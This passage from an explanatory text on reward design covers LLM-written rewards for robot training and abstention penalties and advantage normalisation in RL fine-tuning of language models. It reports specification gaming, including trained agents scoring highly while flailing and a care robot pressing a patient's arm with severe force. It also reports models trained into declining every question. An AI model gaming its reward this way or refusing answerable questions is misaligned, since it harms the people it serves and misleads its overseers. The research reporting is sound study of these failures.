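Another test compared ways of dividing a fixed number of Eureka's trainings into rounds. With 16 trainings, the division made little difference on seven of ten Meta-World tasks. On the other three, writing all 16 rewards at once gave the worst results, so feedback helped. With 80 trainings, writing all 80 rewards at once without feedback came within about 0.02, on average, of schedules that revised the rewards over five rounds. With that many trainings, much of Eureka's success on these tasks seems to come from trying many drafts and keeping the best.

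The BIRD results come only from robot control tasks, and the researchers tested only one language model as the reward writer. The benchmarks are public, so the model may have seen their rewards in its training data, which could explain some of the good first drafts.

### High scores and strange movements

Two of the BIRD researchers also watched 257 video clips of trained agents. Without knowing which method had produced each agent, they rated whether it had completed its task and whether it had moved as they would expect. Their completion ratings matched the benchmark scores closely on Meta-World (a rank correlation of 0.78), but less closely on Assistax, which simulates robots that care for patients (0.36), and on the humanoid tasks (0.26).

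The benchmark rewards the humanoid for staying upright, moving forward at a certain speed and using little effort. Of 67 trained agents, 9 earned more than 75 per cent of the reward needed for success, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Some flailed their limbs as they moved. To check that the problem was the reward and not the training, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained agents.

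In one task from the Assistax benchmark, a robot arm has to scratch a patient's itch. One agent scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. The reward already included a term for contact force, so including the right term was not enough to keep the force within safe limits. The agent scored poorly on a second measure, which Assistax provides to represent the patient's preferences, but the search had not used that measure.

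An image model might have missed the problem, because force is hard to see on video. The automatic judge was least accurate on the best agents. Its ratings of high-scoring agents differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on this kind of judge therefore gets weaker guidance as its agents improve. The judge also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, until a person noticed.

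The study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. They agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83) but less well on naturalness (0.54), which makes natural movement hard for an automatic search to target. The humanoid results are more reliable, since 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

### New environments and real robots

A language model can take over revising the reward function, but the designer still has to run the trainings. At four hours per run, the time needed to train the four-legged robot on a laptop, one search of 40 trainings takes almost a week, and Eureka's full 400 take more than two months. On faster hardware, each humanoid search in BIRD used about 24 hours of a high-end graphics processor. Gao and colleagues say that RF-Agent does not remove the need for repeated training.

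Each search also returns a reward for one task. BIRD scores every reward in the environment where the search found it, so its results don't show whether the weights would still work for a heavier robot or a longer route. Cheng and colleagues partly tested this with DERL. They searched for a reward on four kinds of household task and tested the resulting agents on two other kinds. The agents succeeded 65.0 per cent of the time, compared with 56.3 per cent for an earlier method with a hand-designed reward and 29.7 per cent for agents rewarded only for success. The agents coped with new tasks, but in the same simulated household and with the same four measures. The researchers ran a new search for a set of science tasks.

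DrEureka, a successor to Eureka, trains agents in a simulator to control real robots. It prompts the language model to write rewards that favour stable, smooth motion. It then finds the range of friction, mass and similar quantities over which the trained agent still works, and trains new agents with those quantities varied at random. A person compares the results on the real robot.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let coding agents work on real two-armed robots. In the first stage, people recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts at each task, and the agents wrote a program to tell the two apart. The program for inserting a pin into a hole combined a camera view, the gripper's height and an estimate of force. The program for threading a zip tie needed two cameras, because a failure could look like a success from a single view. People reviewed these programs, and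 the agents could not change them afterwards.

In the second stage, the agents rewrote the training code and tested the results on the robots without help. They reached success rates of up to 99 per cent, where an attempt counts as successful if the robot manages the task within eight tries. In simulation, all three coding agents succeeded at pushing a T-shaped block into place, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and contact vary between trials.

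The agents in *ENPIRE* wrote the measure of success rather than a weighted reward. No simulator supplies that measure on a real robot, so someone must create it before any search over rewards can begin. Xiao and colleagues reduced this work to a few recordings and a review for each task, but a person still had to decide which recordings showed success.

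## Reward weights in training language models

Developers also train language models themselves by reinforcement learning, and an episode is then a single answer. The state is the question plus the text so far, each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and most of the reward arrives when the answer is complete. The designer usually combines several terms:

- a reward for correctness, which a program checks against a known solution or by running tests;
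- a reward for format, such as putting the final answer where the program looks for it;
- a length term, because long answers cost more computing time;
- a charge for drifting from the starting model.

The terms can have very different ranges. To train a model to use software tools, *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The penalty for drift is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their starting values. Typical values of β run from 0.001 to 0.05, according to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

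### How sure a model has to be

If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

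The usual remedy is a penalty λ for a wrong answer, with 0 for declining. A model whose answer is right with probability p then expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering, which is positive when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

A designer who wants a threshold of t sets the penalty λ to t/(1 − t), so thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) As in Knox's indifference test for driving, λ is the number of successes that offset one failure.

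Kalai and colleagues note that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which depends on the problem, the application and the users. They therefore suggest stating a threshold in each question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested 11 existing models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that they mostly ignored such statements. On 1,273 medical questions, no model ever declined to answer, even when the stated penalty was 100. On harder science questions, GPT-4o declined 5 per cent of the time with no penalty and 21 per cent with a penalty of 100.

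### Training with different penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a separate copy of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with each of five penalties. They tested each copy on 2,538 competition mathematics problems, with 16 answers to each problem.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
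| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halves the errors and lowers the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 loses about 7.6 right answers for each error avoided, which is worthwhile if one error does as much harm as 10 right answers do good, but not if it does as much harm as 5.

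The model trained on the true penalty did not always score best under it. When the researchers scored every model with a penalty of 2, the one trained with a penalty of 1 came out slightly ahead of the one trained with 2, at 0.753 against 0.749. Small mistakes in choosing λ therefore mattered little here, but larger ones can matter a great deal. On logic puzzles, a different model trained with a penalty of 10 at one stage declined 97 per cent of the easy puzzles before recovering, and with a penalty of 20 it ended up declining everything.

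Mohamadi and colleagues also tried to train one model for all penalties by stating a randomly chosen penalty in each prompt. Its rate of declining to answer varied by only 8 percentage points across the five penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. They conclude that designers still have to choose λ by experiment.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, kept the penalty at 1 and varied the reward for declining. They tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions with retrieved documents. With a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for everything else, the model got 60.3 per cent right and 39.5 per cent wrong, and almost never declined. The table shows the results when declining had its own reward, with two ways of scoring them in the last two columns.

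| Reward for declining | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right minus wrong | Same, plus half of declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 51.6 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for declining to answer is best. Their main score, right answers minus wrong answers, also values declining at 0. If the designer thinks an honest "I don't know" is worth half a right answer, the reward of 0.5 does best. The experiment shows the results of training with each reward, but the designer has to decide what an honest refusal is worth.

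The same reward can have very different effects on two models. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-4B on four-option medical questions, again with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. If the reward for declining is r, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability of being correct, is above (1 + r)/2.

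| Reward for declining | Threshold | Granite: right, wrong, declined | Qwen: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Neither model declined to answer at −0.5, where the threshold is no higher than the success rate of a random guess. At 0.3, Granite stopped answering altogether, while Qwen still answered most questions. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the two models at 0.3 is far larger.

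### Models that stop answering

The threshold describes an ideal agent that judges each question separately. Che and colleagues prove that a model trained by small updates can instead drift towards declining to answer every question.

Suppose a model gets half of its questions right 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent of the time, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. Answering earns an average of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 on the first kind and 0.1 − 2.7 = −2.6 on the second. The best policy answers only the first kind and averages 0.3 per question, while answering everything averages −1. If the model's tendency to answer is largely shared between questions, the losses on the second kind also make it less likely to answer the first.

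The penalty for drifting from the starting model seems designed to prevent this, but it is too small. If a model starts by answering 88 per cent of questions, declining all of them gives a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.11 per question, while no longer answering raises the reward by 0.88.

The penalty also has less effect as the model stops answering. If P is the probability of answering, the reward and the penalty both change the model's tendency to answer in proportion to P(1 − P). This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand, so a model that has almost stopped answering is very slow to start again. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.88 towards 0, so the training curve looks like progress.

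One condition for this collapse is that answering every question earns less reward than declining. Granite's results fit this condition well. Before training, it got 46.8 per cent of the questions right, which is below the two higher thresholds in the table and above the two lower ones, and it declined most questions only in the two settings with the higher thresholds. Qwen started at 67.5 per cent, above all four thresholds. Jha and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the proof covers simplified models rather than ordinary language models. In their own tests, Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve.

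In one proposal, the model always answers and also reports its confidence c. It earns a reward for being right plus a score of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected score is highest when c equals the true chance of being right. The designer applies the threshold after training and can change λ without retraining.

This may reduce performance when errors carry a large penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model to report its confidence in a similar way and compared it with their own models on the mathematics problems. At a penalty of 1, the two approaches performed similarly. At a penalty of 10, applying the threshold of 0.91 to the reported confidence resulted in 42.7 per cent of problems answered correctly and 2.6 per cent incorrectly, while the model trained on the penalty answered 62.9 per cent correctly and 2.8 per cent incorrectly.

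### How group normalisation changes the weights

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and the algorithm turns each answer's reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm divides by the spread of rewards in each group, so the effective weight of a reward term depends on what else varies within the group.

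Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a long answer loses 0.1. On an easy question, all four answers in a group are right and two are long, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.05, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. With a length penalty of 0.001, the advantages would be almost the same.

On a harder question, two answers are right and two are wrong, with one short and one long answer in each pair. The rewards are 1, 0.9, 0 and −0.1, and the advantages are about 1.09, 0.90, −0.90 and −1.09. The advantages of the two right answers differ by about 0.2, compared with 2 on the easy question, so the same length penalty has a tenth of the effect here.

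The next table gives the difference in advantage between a short and a long answer that are equally correct. It assumes large groups in which half of the right answers and half of the wrong answers are long.

| Share of answers that are right | Length penalty of 0.1 | Length penalty of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.003 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| 100% or 0% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

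As the model improves, more of its groups of answers are entirely right, and the length penalty gains influence even though the penalty itself is unchanged. The same happens on questions the model never gets right, where it learns only to give shorter wrong answers, even if a longer attempt might eventually have succeeded.

Normalisation can also cancel the effect of the size of the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose the model declines to answer in seven of eight samples, for a reward of 0, and attempts the question in the eighth. The attempt's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues show that every penalty then acts like a penalty of 1. A designer who chose a penalty of 9 to get a threshold of 0.9 gets a threshold of 0.5 instead, and the algorithm pushes the model towards answering questions that it has only a 60 per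 cent chance of getting right.

### Dropping the division

The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean and leave out the division. A long answer then scores 0.1 less than an equally correct short one in both groups above, and the wrong-answer penalty keeps its intended threshold. The designer still chooses the 0.1 and the λ, but they now count the same on every question.

In practice this can make a term too weak to learn from. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to use tools, with five runs for each method. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3 per cent of outputs had the correct format and average accuracy was 30.2 per cent. Without the division, no outputs had the correct format and average accuracy was slightly lower, at 29.3 per cent. The division may have helped by magnifying the small format reward in groups where the answers were otherwise equally good. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained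 without the division, on their logic puzzles, and format errors nearly vanished, so the failure is not universal. Their penalty for bad format was half the penalty for a wrong answer, so it grew with λ.

### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, normalises each reward within the group before adding them up:

1. For every term, subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation.
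2. Multiply each result by the term's weight and add them.
3. Normalise the totals across the whole batch of questions, which keeps their overall size stable.

In both groups above, the length term becomes +1 for short answers and −1 for long ones before weighting. With a weight of 0.1, the difference between short and long is 0.2 on both the easy and the hard question, before the last step rescales both equally. However, the original size of the length penalty no longer matters. A designer who sets the penalty to 0.1 but leaves the weight at 1 makes brevity count as much as correctness on the harder question.

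The effective weight also depends on how common each outcome is, as with the separately normalised collision penalty. The difference between short and long answers before weighting is 2 if half of the answers are long, and 4.1 if only one in 16 is.

On the tool task, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2 to 32.8 per cent and correct format from 76.3 to 80.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues then trained a model from DeepSeek with seven billion parameters on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They also tried a conditional length reward, which an answer earns only if it is right. These are the results on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems:

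| Training | Right | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Gaps of two or three points are weak evidence with so few problems, and GRPO was slightly ahead of GDPO on two of the other four mathematics tests under the ordinary length reward. But both methods lost some accuracy on AIME by shortening the answers. A designer who cares more about accuracy would want to lower the weight on length to regain it.

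Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had less effect than expected. It changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and did not always raise it. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues explain that staying short is much easier than answering correctly, so the model learns to stay short first at almost any weight.

The conditional reward removes this shortcut, since a short wrong answer earns nothing. It also stops the model from learning brevity on questions it never gets right. With this change, lowering the weight steadily allowed more long answers. The designer still chooses the weight and the 4,000-token limit, and also decides that correctness comes first. *GDPO*'s successors leave the weights to the designer too. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a model to search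 for information, uses the method with a weighted sum of the normalised rewards.

### Changing the weights during training

Fixed weights don't reflect which skills the model has already learned. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the weights according to how fast the model is progressing on each objective. The paper reports better trade-offs than fixed weights on every objective it measured. The adjustments happen during a single run, whereas DERL trains a separate agent for each formula it tries.

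Such a method produces a set of Pareto-optimal models. One may be more accurate, while another may give shorter answers. To pick one, the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for shorter answers.
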